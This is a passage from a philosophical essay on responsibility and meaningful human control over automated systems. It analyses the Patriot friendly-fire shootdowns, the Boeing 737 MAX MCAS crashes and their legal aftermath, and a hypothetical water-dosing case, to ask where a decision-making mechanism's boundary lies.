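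An Army board recommended a formal reprimand for the director, who could have aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thought the recommendation relied on hindsight, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. Central Command told the Post that no disciplinary action was warranted. Central Command had also found no negligence by the crew that shot down the Tornado, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). So although the Patriot crews had limited control, they mostly did not become moral crumple zones.

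### What the Army knew before the war

The Defense Science Board found three main weaknesses. Mode 4 had "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had been determined enough to fix it. Patriot, warning aircraft and ships did not share enough information, so a battery could be "very much alone". Finally, the Army had designed Patriot's automatic procedures for heavy missile attacks, but the skies over Iraq were full of friendly aircraft.

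This last weakness was so dangerous because coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights, while Patriot faced only nine ballistic missiles. If the software mistook just one friendly flight in 4,000 for a missile, it would produce about ten false alarms, and a crew that fired at every alarm would hit a friendly aircraft about as often as an enemy missile. In fact, two of the 11 American Patriot engagements were against friendly aircraft.

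The Army had some warning. Hawley (2007) reports that operational tests had revealed classification problems, but that this information never made it into crew training. He had also written a paper in 1992 about the dangers of relying on Patriot's automatic mode. After the shootdowns, an officer who had worked on the Army's investigation told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened.

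Patriot training had narrowed before the shootdowns. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), control officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had "atrophied". The Army's board of inquiry concluded that Patriot was too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard".

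### How MCAS worked

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and Boeing mounted them further forward and higher. When the aircraft flew with its nose high, the engine casings produced extra lift, which made it too easy to pull the nose up further. To correct this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). MCAS turned the horizontal part of the tail to push the nose down when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up and the *angle of attack* (the angle at which the wings meet the air) became too steep.

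MCAS originally worked only at high speed and required two signals, a steep angle of attack and a strong acceleration. It could move the tail by up to 0.6 degrees. In 2016, Boeing extended it to lower speeds, removed the second signal and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. MCAS kept its name and general purpose, but people could infer little about the second version from evidence that the first was safe, much as the pharmacist could infer little about her retrained program from her two years of experience.

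The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight. If a pilot pressed the electric trim switches on the control column to bring the nose back up, MCAS stopped. Five seconds after the pilot let go, MCAS could start again if the sensor still showed a steep angle. A single broken sensor could therefore make MCAS push the nose down repeatedly.

Boeing assumed that pilots would treat this as a *runaway stabiliser*, a fault 737 pilots were already trained to handle. The procedure was to flip two cutout switches, which disconnected the electric motor that moved the tail, and then turn a wheel by hand. Federal guidance assumed pilots would respond within about four seconds. According to the 2020 report by the majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator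 in 2012 and called the result "catastrophic".

Boeing also persuaded the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Many pilots moved from older 737s to the MAX after a short course on a computer or tablet.

### Two flights

Before Lion Air flight 610, mechanics fitted a second-hand angle-of-attack sensor that read 21 degrees too high. MCAS activated on the aircraft's next flight, but the crew, with an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, flipped the cutout switches and reached Jakarta. They didn't fully describe the problem in the maintenance log, so the airline kept the aircraft in service.

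The following morning, 29 October 2018, flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a different crew. The control column shook to warn of a stall, and the instruments showed conflicting speeds and heights. Once the flaps were up, MCAS, a system neither pilot had been told about, began pushing the nose down. The captain brought it back up more than 20 times, then handed control to the first officer without explaining what he had been doing. The first officer's corrections were too short, and the aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

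The Ethiopian Airlines pilots had more information when Flight 302 left Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. The left sensor failed soon after take-off, and MCAS pushed the nose down. The pilots flipped the cutout switches, as Boeing and the FAA had instructed after the first crash. But they had left the engines near take-off power, and the aircraft was soon flying so fast that they could not turn the trim wheel by hand. They apparently switched the electric motor back on, MCAS activated again, and the aircraft crashed about six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board.

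### How much was pilot error?

Investigators agree that false sensor readings set off MCAS. They disagree about how far the pilots should have been able to cope with it.

The previous Lion Air crew had shown that recovery was possible. Indonesia's final report, published in 2019, listed nine contributing factors. Most concerned the design, certification or maintenance of the aircraft, but one was how the crew on the fatal flight managed the emergency and worked together. The journalist William Langewiesche went further in the *New York Times Magazine* that year, arguing that weak flying skills had turned a manageable fault into two disasters.

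Ethiopia's final report, published in 2022, attributed the second crash to MCAS. The American NTSB agreed that MCAS was part of the probable cause, but objected that the Ethiopian investigators had said too little about the crew. In its view, the pilots could have saved the aircraft by reducing power and following the existing procedures. French investigators also criticised the crew's actions before MCAS first activated. None of these parties was entirely detached, since the NTSB represented the country that built the aircraft and the Ethiopian investigators represented the country whose state airline flew it.

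Chesley Sullenberger, who had landed an airliner on the Hudson River in 2009, tried the 737 MAX emergency in a simulator. He told Congress in 2019 that, even knowing what was coming, he could see how crews would have run out of time and altitude. The NTSB pointed out the same year that Boeing had tested pilots' responses to an unexpected movement of the tail without the other alarms that a faulty sensor would set off.

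I think both sides are right about different questions. The pilots could have saved the aircraft, and the Ethiopian crew's failure to reduce power was a serious mistake. But that doesn't justify a design that depended on every crew finding the right response amid several alarms. Boeing's own test pilot had responded slowly, which was a reason to expect that many crews would struggle.

### Testing the three boundaries

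The table applies the three boundaries to both systems. The Patriot rows describe the Tornado shootdown because its facts are clearer than those of the F/A-18 shootdown.

| Mechanism | Reasons it could register | Reasons it could act on | Who could own it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot crew | What they saw on the screen and heard by radio | Any sign that the target was friendly | The crew |
| Patriot crew and software | The target's flight path and any IFF reply | A changed path or a reply, but not a friendly aircraft with broken IFF | The crew, but only weakly |
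| Army, air command and Royal Air Force | Poor IFF, misclassification in tests and weak training | All of these, over months or years | Each organisation, for its own part |
| MAX pilots | The falling nose and conflicting alarms | The falling nose, and the cause if they could identify it | The pilots |
| MAX pilots and MCAS | One sensor's reading and the pilots' corrections | The corrections, but only briefly unless the pilots used the cutout switches | Nobody on the first flight, the crew in part on the second |
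| Boeing and the FAA | Reliance on one sensor, slow responses in tests and later a crash | All of these, over months | Boeing for MCAS, the FAA for its oversight |

Under the operator boundary, the Patriot crew passes if we suppose they had accurate information, as we did for the nurse with the pump. They would not have fired at an aircraft they recognised as British. They guided the launch, and their excuse is that they reasonably believed a missile was about to hit them.

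The MAX pilots pass in a different way. They saw the nose drop and kept trying to raise it, so their reasoning responded to the best reason they had. But the dive came from MCAS, which counteracted their corrections, and not from their reasoning, much as Jones's shot would have come from Black if Black had stepped in. The pilots had guidance control of their corrections but not of the dive. They may still be responsible for failing to stop it if they could reasonably have been expected to know how, which is much harder to say of the Lion Air crew than of the Ethiopian one.

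The result is worse if we count the software as part of the mechanism. The Patriot crew accepted the software's classification without reassessing it, so by the rule we used for AI advice, the software was part of what decided. Together, the crew and software could respond to an IFF reply, but not to a friendly aircraft that was unable to reply. They therefore satisfy weak reactivity but fail under Todd and Tognazzini's repair. Having a person approve each launch had not made the mechanism responsive to the reason that mattered, because that person relied on the same information as the software.

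MCAS and the pilots fail for another reason. The sensor was wrong, which was a good reason not to push the nose down. The aircraft had a second sensor that could have revealed the error, but MCAS didn't compare the two. The pilots could make up for this by disconnecting the motor, as the crew of the previous Lion Air flight did. That flight shows that the mechanism satisfies weak reactivity only if a crew with an off-duty pilot helping is the same kind of mechanism as flight 610's crew. Fischer and Ravizza's definition doesn't settle whether it is, so the generality problem arises again.

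The two cases also differ in ownership. The Patriot crew knew that classification was automatic and could, in principle, have accepted responsibility for relying on it. But the Army had given them a false impression of its reliability, so their view of what they were doing was not properly based on evidence. The Lion Air pilots could not own MCAS, because nobody had told them about it. The Ethiopian Airlines pilots had instructions for dealing with it, so they had some claim to own their response, but hardly to own MCAS itself.

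An organisation is part of the deciding mechanism only if it can respond in time. Nobody at Boeing or the FAA could have helped either crew during the few minutes they had, so both organisations are part of the history of the dives but not of the mechanism that controlled them. The Tornado case is less clear. With a working data link, battalion headquarters might have used the minute available to warn the Patriot crew that the target was friendly. Headquarters would then have been part of the mechanism that decided whether to fire, but the equipment for the link was still in transit. If the crew had only ten seconds, even a good link might not have been enough.

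Over longer periods, both organisational mechanisms pass, because people in them could recognise the dangers and had the means to reduce them. This also makes them hard to excuse. It is less clear who owned each arrangement as a whole. In Iraq, the land commander had operational command of the Patriot units, an air operations centre had tactical control of all air defence, and the Royal Air Force maintained the Tornado's IFF. The air operations centre had the best claim to own the whole arrangement, but it did not train the Patriot crews or write their software.

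### Who knew what about MCAS

The FAA lets some Boeing employees check parts of the company's designs on its behalf, which makes it hard to separate the manufacturer from the regulator. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from ten aviation authorities and NASA, examined the arrangement in 2019. It found that Boeing had not presented MCAS to the FAA as a complete and integrated function, and that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's work independently. It also found signs of undue pressure on some of the Boeing employees doing these checks.

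People at both Boeing and the FAA knew that MCAS now worked at lower speeds, but the group that most needed to know, the FAA group that decides how much training pilots need, did not. When Boeing settled a criminal charge in 2021, it admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived this group. Other Boeing employees had disclosed the change to different FAA officials, who were assessing whether the aircraft was safe to fly.

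If we treat Boeing and the FAA as one large mechanism, we can say it registered the change. But the information could not affect pilots' training unless it reached the people who made decisions about that training. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition shows this problem better than a test of responsiveness does, because it requires that one person both understand the system and expect to answer for its effects. The House committee found faulty assumptions and concealment at Boeing and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA, which suggests few people did both.

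### After the first accident

Each case involved two accidents, so we can look at what the organisations did after the first one instead of imagining how they would have responded to a strong reason.

After the loss of the Tornado, the Army and the air command quickly put the launchers on standby but left the software able to fire automatically. According to Hawley, the new step gave people a chance to reconsider but also created a new way to launch a missile by accident. In the ten days before the loss of the F/A-18, there was probably enough time to make sure everyone knew what "ready" meant, though not to retrain crews or rewrite software.

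Boeing and the FAA had 132 days between the two crashes. Within ten days of the first, Boeing had sent airlines a bulletin and the FAA had ordered them to add instructions to their manuals. Boeing also began changing the software. In December, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix, the MAX might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. They assumed that 99 crews in 100 would respond correctly to the fault, although only two crews were known to have faced it by then, and one of them had crashed.

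The FAA let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. In the FAA's defence, the estimate covered decades, and officials expected the fix within months and thought the new instructions would protect passengers until then. They weighed the reason to ground the aircraft against other reasons and chose a smaller step. This makes the organisations more clearly responsible for carrying on than if they had failed to notice the danger.

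In both cases, the first response relied on operators to catch the machine's errors. Nobody removed the machine's ability to make those errors until after the second accident. The Air Force then barred Patriot units from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019, three days after the Ethiopian crash, and let it return in late 2020 after Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors and activate only once for each steep climb.

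These organisations resemble Brown, who would refuse his drug only for a very strong reason. According to Fischer and Ravizza, a mechanism that can react to one sufficient reason can react to any, so the grounding in March shows that the FAA could have grounded the aircraft in November. A critic could follow McKenna and reply that the FAA's mechanism reacted only to strong reasons. By 13 March, satellite data had linked the two crashes, and China, the European Union and others had grounded the aircraft. Perhaps the FAA would not have acted on anything less.

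I think the evidence supports Fischer and Ravizza here. The FAA had the legal power to ground the aircraft in November and an analysis in December that showed why it might need to. It had already reacted to the first crash by ordering new instructions, so we don't have to assume that reactivity is all of a piece and infer that it could act on such a reason from its reaction to a quite different one, as we did with Brown. But a test that asks only whether an organisation could have reacted is not demanding enough for passengers, who need it to react in time.

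The Army's later record is less reassuring. It accepted that Patriot could be wrong, added checks on decisions to fire, and included cases like the two shootdowns in its training. Yet Hawley (2007) reports that in a 2006 operational test of new software, crews shot down simulated friendly aircraft too often. The Army's changes hadn't yet made the crew and the software responsive enough.

### How the case against Boeing ended

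In January 2021, the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States over what the two technical pilots had told the FAA, not over the decision to let MCAS depend on one sensor. Under a deferred prosecution agreement, Boeing admitted responsibility for the pilots' acts and avoided trial. One of the two, Boeing's former chief technical pilot for the MAX, was the only person to stand trial over the deception, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

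According to the Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company*, the department found in May 2024 that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to set up a proper programme to prevent fraud. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but the court rejected the plea deal that December. In May 2025, the two sides signed an agreement not to prosecute, and on 6 November the court dismissed the charge.

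Fortune (2025) reports that Boeing agreed to pay or invest a further $1.1 billion in fines, compensation for families and safety measures, and could choose its own compliance consultant instead of having an independent monitor. Judge Reed O'Connor said the deal failed to secure "the necessary accountability" but that he had no authority to reject it, according to Insurance Journal (2026). An independent monitor would have been a way to make sure Boeing responded to future warnings, so the families had reason to care about the monitor as well as punishment.

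Some of the families appealed. On 31 March, the Fifth Circuit ruled against them in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026), holding that prosecutors had not violated the families' rights and that it had no power to review the dismissal itself. Their lawyer complained in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026) that in 2023 the same court had called their challenge to the 2021 agreement premature, and now said it came too late. The court refused to rehear the case in May (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*).

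The Fifth Circuit's ruling attributes both crashes to "pilots' unfamiliarity with Boeing's changes" to MCAS. This describes the Lion Air crash better than the Ethiopian one, since the Ethiopian crew knew enough to use the cutout switches. It also leaves out the faulty sensors and the decision to have MCAS rely on only one sensor. The court was giving background to a dispute about victims' rights, so we shouldn't treat its statement as a finding about who had control.

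Boeing has accepted more responsibility in the civil courts. In August 2026, a Boeing representative admitted full responsibility for the Ethiopian crash in a public courtroom for the first time, according to *Widow of UN worker killed in 2019 Boeing 737 Max crash* (Finn, 2026). The Chicago jury awarded $29 million to the family of Mick Ryan, a United Nations employee who died on the flight, as *U.S. jury awards US$29M damages to Boeing 737 Max victim’s family* (CP24, 2026) reports. By accepting full liability, Boeing agreed to answer for the whole loss, but this did not settle whether the pilots could have saved the aircraft, or which people at Boeing had enough knowledge and authority to prevent the crash.

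## What settles the boundary when the criteria disagree?

In the Tornado shootdown, the Patriot crew passed the test when assessed alone but failed it when assessed together with the software. We have used four criteria to choose between such results, and they can disagree: whether changing a part changes the whole, whether a device did the weighing for someone, whether an organisation could respond in time, and whether anybody owned the mechanism.

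Suppose a water company uses software to calculate how much chlorine to add to a town's supply. An operator approves each dose. She also tests the water by hand every hour, but has stopped looking at the results unless the software prompts her for them. A supervisor in another town gets an alert about any unusually large dose and has an hour to reverse it before the water reaches people's homes. One morning a sensor fails, and the software recommends ten times the usual dose. The operator thinks the number looks high but approves it. The supervisor puts the alert aside to deal with a burst pipe, and dozens of people fall ill.

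The supervisor had time to respond, so by that criterion she is part of the mechanism. But the operator doesn't know what the supervisor checks, so the operator can hardly own a mechanism that includes the supervisor. Craver's experiments support including the software, since blocking it would change the dose. It is less clear whether our rule for AI advice includes it, because the operator did a little of the weighing herself. We could settle these disagreements by finding a better theory of mechanisms, or by drawing the boundary on the basis of our interests or of morality.

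### A better theory of mechanisms

A realist would say that there is a fact about where the water company's mechanism ends, and that we need a better theory to find it. One candidate comes from Herbert Simon's work on complex systems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) explains that Simon thought the parts of a system have more and stronger causal relations with each other than with things outside it. We could draw the boundary where those relations become fewer and weaker. The operator and the software interact all day, but the supervisor rarely does anything, so this test would leave her outside even though she had the last chance to stop the dose.

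Franklin-Hall (2016), in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, doubts that the existing tests can even identify a mechanism's proper parts. When chemicals reach one end of a neuron, it releases other chemicals at the opposite end. Textbooks explain this with membranes, channels and charged particles. Franklin-Hall imagines someone instead dividing the neuron into four chunks and saying that each chunk changes the next until the last one releases the chemicals. This account is true and describes real causes, but it is a poor explanation.

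She then applies Craver's requirements for a good part to a quarter of a neuron. Scientists can detect its properties with several kinds of instrument, change it to affect other things, and find it in healthy cells. Its relevant properties are as stable as the behaviour they explain. It even passes the test of mutual manipulability, because interfering with the quarter changes what the neuron does, and stimulating the neuron changes what the quarter does.

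Both descriptions of the neuron agree on where it ends, so the objection isn't directly about outer boundaries. But we have the same freedom when we group people and machines. The operator and the sensor without the software, or everyone on the morning shift, might also pass these tests.

A realist could reply that a real mechanism must have a function. Garson defends a view like this in *Functional Sense of Mechanism*, while allowing for several theories of function. On one of them, a thing's function is what evolution, learning or a designer selected it to do. The supervisor's alert would then be part of the dosing mechanism if the company had set it up to keep the water safe, but not if it had set it up to save money on chlorine. This seems wrong for our purposes, since the supervisor could have stopped the poisoning either way. It also makes the boundary depend on the company's intentions,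 which is odd for a realist.

Coelho Mollo's *Against computational perspectivalism* defends the realist view that what a computer computes doesn't depend on our perspective. Even if this is right, it settles only what the software computed, not whether that computation was part of the operator's decision.

I think the main objection to realism is that the operator's approval and the poisoning of the town have different mechanisms, as the driver's decision and the car's late braking did. A better theory might show where each mechanism ends, but it couldn't settle which one to test for responsibility. Craver himself argues in *Mechanisms and natural kinds* that convention plays a partial but unavoidable role in deciding where one mechanism ends and another begins.

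### Letting our interests decide

Craver went further in 2013. According to *Mechanistic Hierarchy Realism and Function Perspectivalism*, he held that there are only causal relations in the world and no true functions, and that we attribute functions to things to explain what interests us. A grandfather clock, for example, can tell the time or hold a door open. Its gears are working parts only if we are interested in the time, and the weight of its cabinet is one only if we are interested in the door.

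Craver also seems to hold that a mechanism's levels of parts are real. *Mechanistic Hierarchy Realism and Function Perspectivalism* argues that he can't hold both views. When neuron A signals to neuron B, the two are parts on the same level. But a group of neurons can also produce an electric field that changes how a single neuron fires. If B belongs to a group whose field affects A, then B is on a lower level than A, because B is part of something that acts on A.

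Whether we treat the operator as part of the company can also depend on which question we ask. She is part of it if we ask why the company poisoned its customers. But if we ask why she approved the dose, the company is an outside influence on her, through its training and targets.

Mark Heller gave a similar answer to the generality problem in 1995. He argued that we don't need a general principle to say which type of process must be reliable, because the context in which we speak picks one out. We call cars reliable without such a principle. Conee and Feldman reply that context rarely picks out a single type, and that a speaker may have the wrong process in mind. In their example, Jones thinks that Smith identified a bird from a brief glimpse in poor light, when Smith actually recognised its song. Jones's mistaken idea of the process can't determine whether Smith's belief is justified.

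*Reliabilism and Relativism* (2015) avoids this problem by replacing what people have in mind with what their purpose requires. An impatient driver crashes at a roundabout where bad traffic has caused many crashes. A jury deciding who was responsible should focus on his impatience, while a planner trying to improve the city's transport should focus on the traffic. Even if nobody tells the jury that he drove recklessly, his recklessness is still the best explanation for its purpose.

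The main objection to letting interests decide is that the people with the strongest interests may choose the boundary that clears them of blame. Before the poisoning, the water company could tell a regulator that its dosing is under control because a supervisor can reverse any dangerous dose. Afterwards, it could tell a court that the operator had the correct test result on her desk and ignored it. Both statements are true, but the company would be using a wide boundary to get its permit and a narrow one to avoid blame. Similarly, an army could investigate whether a crew followed the rules of engagement without investigating who wrote them.

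The distinction between what people have in mind and what their purpose requires is a partial answer. If the court wants to know who was responsible, the company's wish to avoid paying is irrelevant, and the court has to consider the supervisor whether or not the company mentions her. But a powerful organisation can still influence which question an inquiry addresses. And *Reliabilism and Relativism* admits that no formula derives the best explanation from a purpose, so two honest investigators with the same purpose could still disagree.

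### Letting morality decide

To find out who was responsible, perhaps we should draw the boundary by asking whose reasons *ought* to count. Veluwenkamp (2022) provides part of the basis for this view in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, although he doesn't propose it as a rule for drawing boundaries. He distinguishes *motivating* reasons, the beliefs and desires that lead someone to act, from *normative* reasons, the facts that count in favour of acting. If Alida takes an umbrella to work because she wrongly believes it will rain, she has a motivating reason to take it but no normative one.

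Veluwenkamp thinks that if tracking is based on theories like Fischer and Ravizza's, it should concern normative reasons. Work on meaningful human control often describes tracking in terms of people's intentions and plans, which are closer to motivating reasons. Veluwenkamp considers this a mistake, since a drug addict with irresistible desires acts on her motivating reasons but lacks control because she can't respond to the good reasons she has to stop.

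Veluwenkamp's reading would change Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's verdict on the commander who knowingly uses an unlawful weapon. Her weapon would then probably fail the tracking condition, because it doesn't respond to the presence of civilians, which is a reason not to attack regardless of what she wants.

But normative reasons may not be specific to any one person. If I have a reason to visit a woman because she is *my* mother, that reason is *agent-relative*. If my reason is only that a visit would make her happy, it is *agent-neutral*, and anyone who could visit her has it too. Classical utilitarians think all moral reasons are agent-neutral. If they are right, the danger to the townspeople was as much a reason for the software's designer as for the operator, so knowing which reasons ought to count doesn't tell us whom to include. Veluwenkamp observes that we would have to identify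 the relevant people before we could say which reasons were theirs.

This leads to the main objection, that the moral answer is circular:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if it came from her own reasons-responsive mechanism, or if it traces back to something that did.
2. To find out whether the mechanism responds to reasons, we must first know what it includes.
3. On the moral answer, it includes the people who ought to answer for the outcome.
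4. To know who ought to answer for the outcome, we must know who is responsible for it.
5. To know who is responsible for it, we must return to the first step.

If we included the supervisor because we already thought her responsible, the test couldn't give us an independent reason to think so. Conee and Feldman's complaint about picking "the suitable type" of horse after the race applies here.

We can try to break the circle by separating who *ought to be* in control from who *was* in control. A lifeguard ought to watch the pool because she took the job. We know this before anyone gets into trouble, and it is still true if someone drugs her coffee and she falls asleep. So we can know that she had a duty to watch without knowing whether she is responsible for a drowning. If the third step refers to duties of this kind, the fourth no longer follows.

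It makes no sense to give someone a duty to control something she can't control, so duties depend on what people can do. This may seem circular, but it isn't, because we can find out what people can generally do by testing them beforehand, without a verdict about any particular accident.

But if we put the lifeguard in the mechanism because she ought to have been watching, we would be testing supervision that never took place, just as people do when they imagine an attentive driver in Vasquez's seat. So we can use duties to decide whose conduct to examine, but not what was in the mechanism that actually ran. I think this is the best use of the moral answer, because it gives us a principled way to choose the question, which the realist and Craver both leave open. The facts about what happened can then settle most of the rest.

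### Verdicts that hold on every boundary

We might not have to choose a single boundary. Olsson (2011), in *The Generality Problem Naturalized*, points out that reliabilists don't strictly need to find one type for each process, only a group of types that are all reliable or all unreliable. Similarly, we could accept a verdict about control only if it holds on every reasonable boundary.

The table compares the failed sensor with two other reasons to stop a dose. One is that chlorine is visibly leaking from the pump in front of the operator. The other is that a supplier has delivered chlorine at twice the labelled strength, which neither the hand test nor the alert would reveal. A mechanism passes if it can recognise the reason present and act on it.

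| Reason to stop the dose | Operator's own judgement | Operator and software | Operator, software and supervisor | Agreed verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking pump | Passes | Passes | Passes | Control |
| Failed sensor | Passes | Fails | Passes | None |
| Wrong label | Fails | Fails | Fails | No control |

The operator's own judgement could respond to the failed sensor because she knows how to use the hand test, but her routine with the software could not, because the software never prompted her for the test result.

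Accepting only the verdicts that every reasonable boundary supports is attractive when a mistake would be very serious, as in a criminal trial, because nobody can escape such a verdict by switching to another of those boundaries. But this rule gives no verdict on the failed sensor, the one case where we needed help. It also rewards obstruction, because adding a boundary can only remove agreed verdicts. To escape one, a company's lawyers would only have to persuade the court that a boundary giving a different verdict was also reasonable.

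Much therefore depends on which boundaries we count as reasonable. We can at least exclude mechanisms that didn't run and organisations that couldn't have responded in time. In the Tempe case, this leaves only Vasquez's actual supervision, either alone or together with the software. On either boundary, nobody had guidance control of the collision in its last seconds.

### A verdict for each person and question

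The other way to work with several boundaries is to ask whether each person controlled their own actions, rather than whether "the system" was under control. This is closer to what Fischer and Ravizza had in mind, and naming a person and an action rules out many boundaries from the start.

At the water company, we would ask whether the operator controlled her approval. It came from a routine that couldn't respond to the failed sensor, but responsibility may trace back to her decision to stop looking at the hand tests. The supervisor probably controlled her decision to leave the dose alone, since she saw the alert and chose to deal with the pipe first, although the pipe may have been a good enough reason. If the managers knew that operators ignored the hand tests, we would also ask why they didn't change the routine.

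All three verdicts can be true, so the company can't protect its managers by proving that the operator was careless. But the company could still leave a question out. And if everyone has a good excuse, we may find no one to hold responsible. We also have to describe each person's mechanism, including whether the operator was acting from her routine or from a general judgement that she failed to use.

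The biggest loss is a single answer about the whole arrangement, which a regulator needs when deciding whether to close the plant. Veluwenkamp's preferred solution to the problem of agent-neutral reasons would help. He would use tracking only to judge whether a system responds to the right reasons and the relevant facts, and tracing alone to determine who is responsible. The regulator could then close the plant because it doesn't respond to failed sensors, without waiting for a decision about whether the operator is responsible. The regulator would still need a boundary for the plant, but a mistake about that boundary would no longer put the blame on the wrong person.

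### Assigning roles before anything goes wrong

Some of these disputes would be easier to settle before a system comes into use. The water company could write down that the operator must compare every dose with the hand test, that the supervisor must, within half an hour, reverse any dose more than twice the usual size, and that a named manager must make sure both have time to do so. Nobody would yet know whom these roles would later clear of responsibility, so they would be harder to design around a particular accident. People who understood and accepted their roles would also have a better claim to own their part of the mechanism.

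A company can predict in general who will be blamed. It could make an operator responsible for "verifying all recommendations" but give her only five seconds for each, which would set her up in advance as a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for errors she had little chance of catching. A role should therefore count only if trials show that ordinary people can perform it under normal working conditions, and someone other than the company should check the trials.

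Even well-designed roles can't settle every case. If the supervisor's chair is empty on a Sunday, we know from her role that somebody should have been watching, but the mechanism that ran that day had no supervisor in it. We would then have to examine the decision to leave the chair empty. And if nobody thought to make anyone responsible for checking the strength of the chlorine, we can't tell from the list of roles whether someone should have been.
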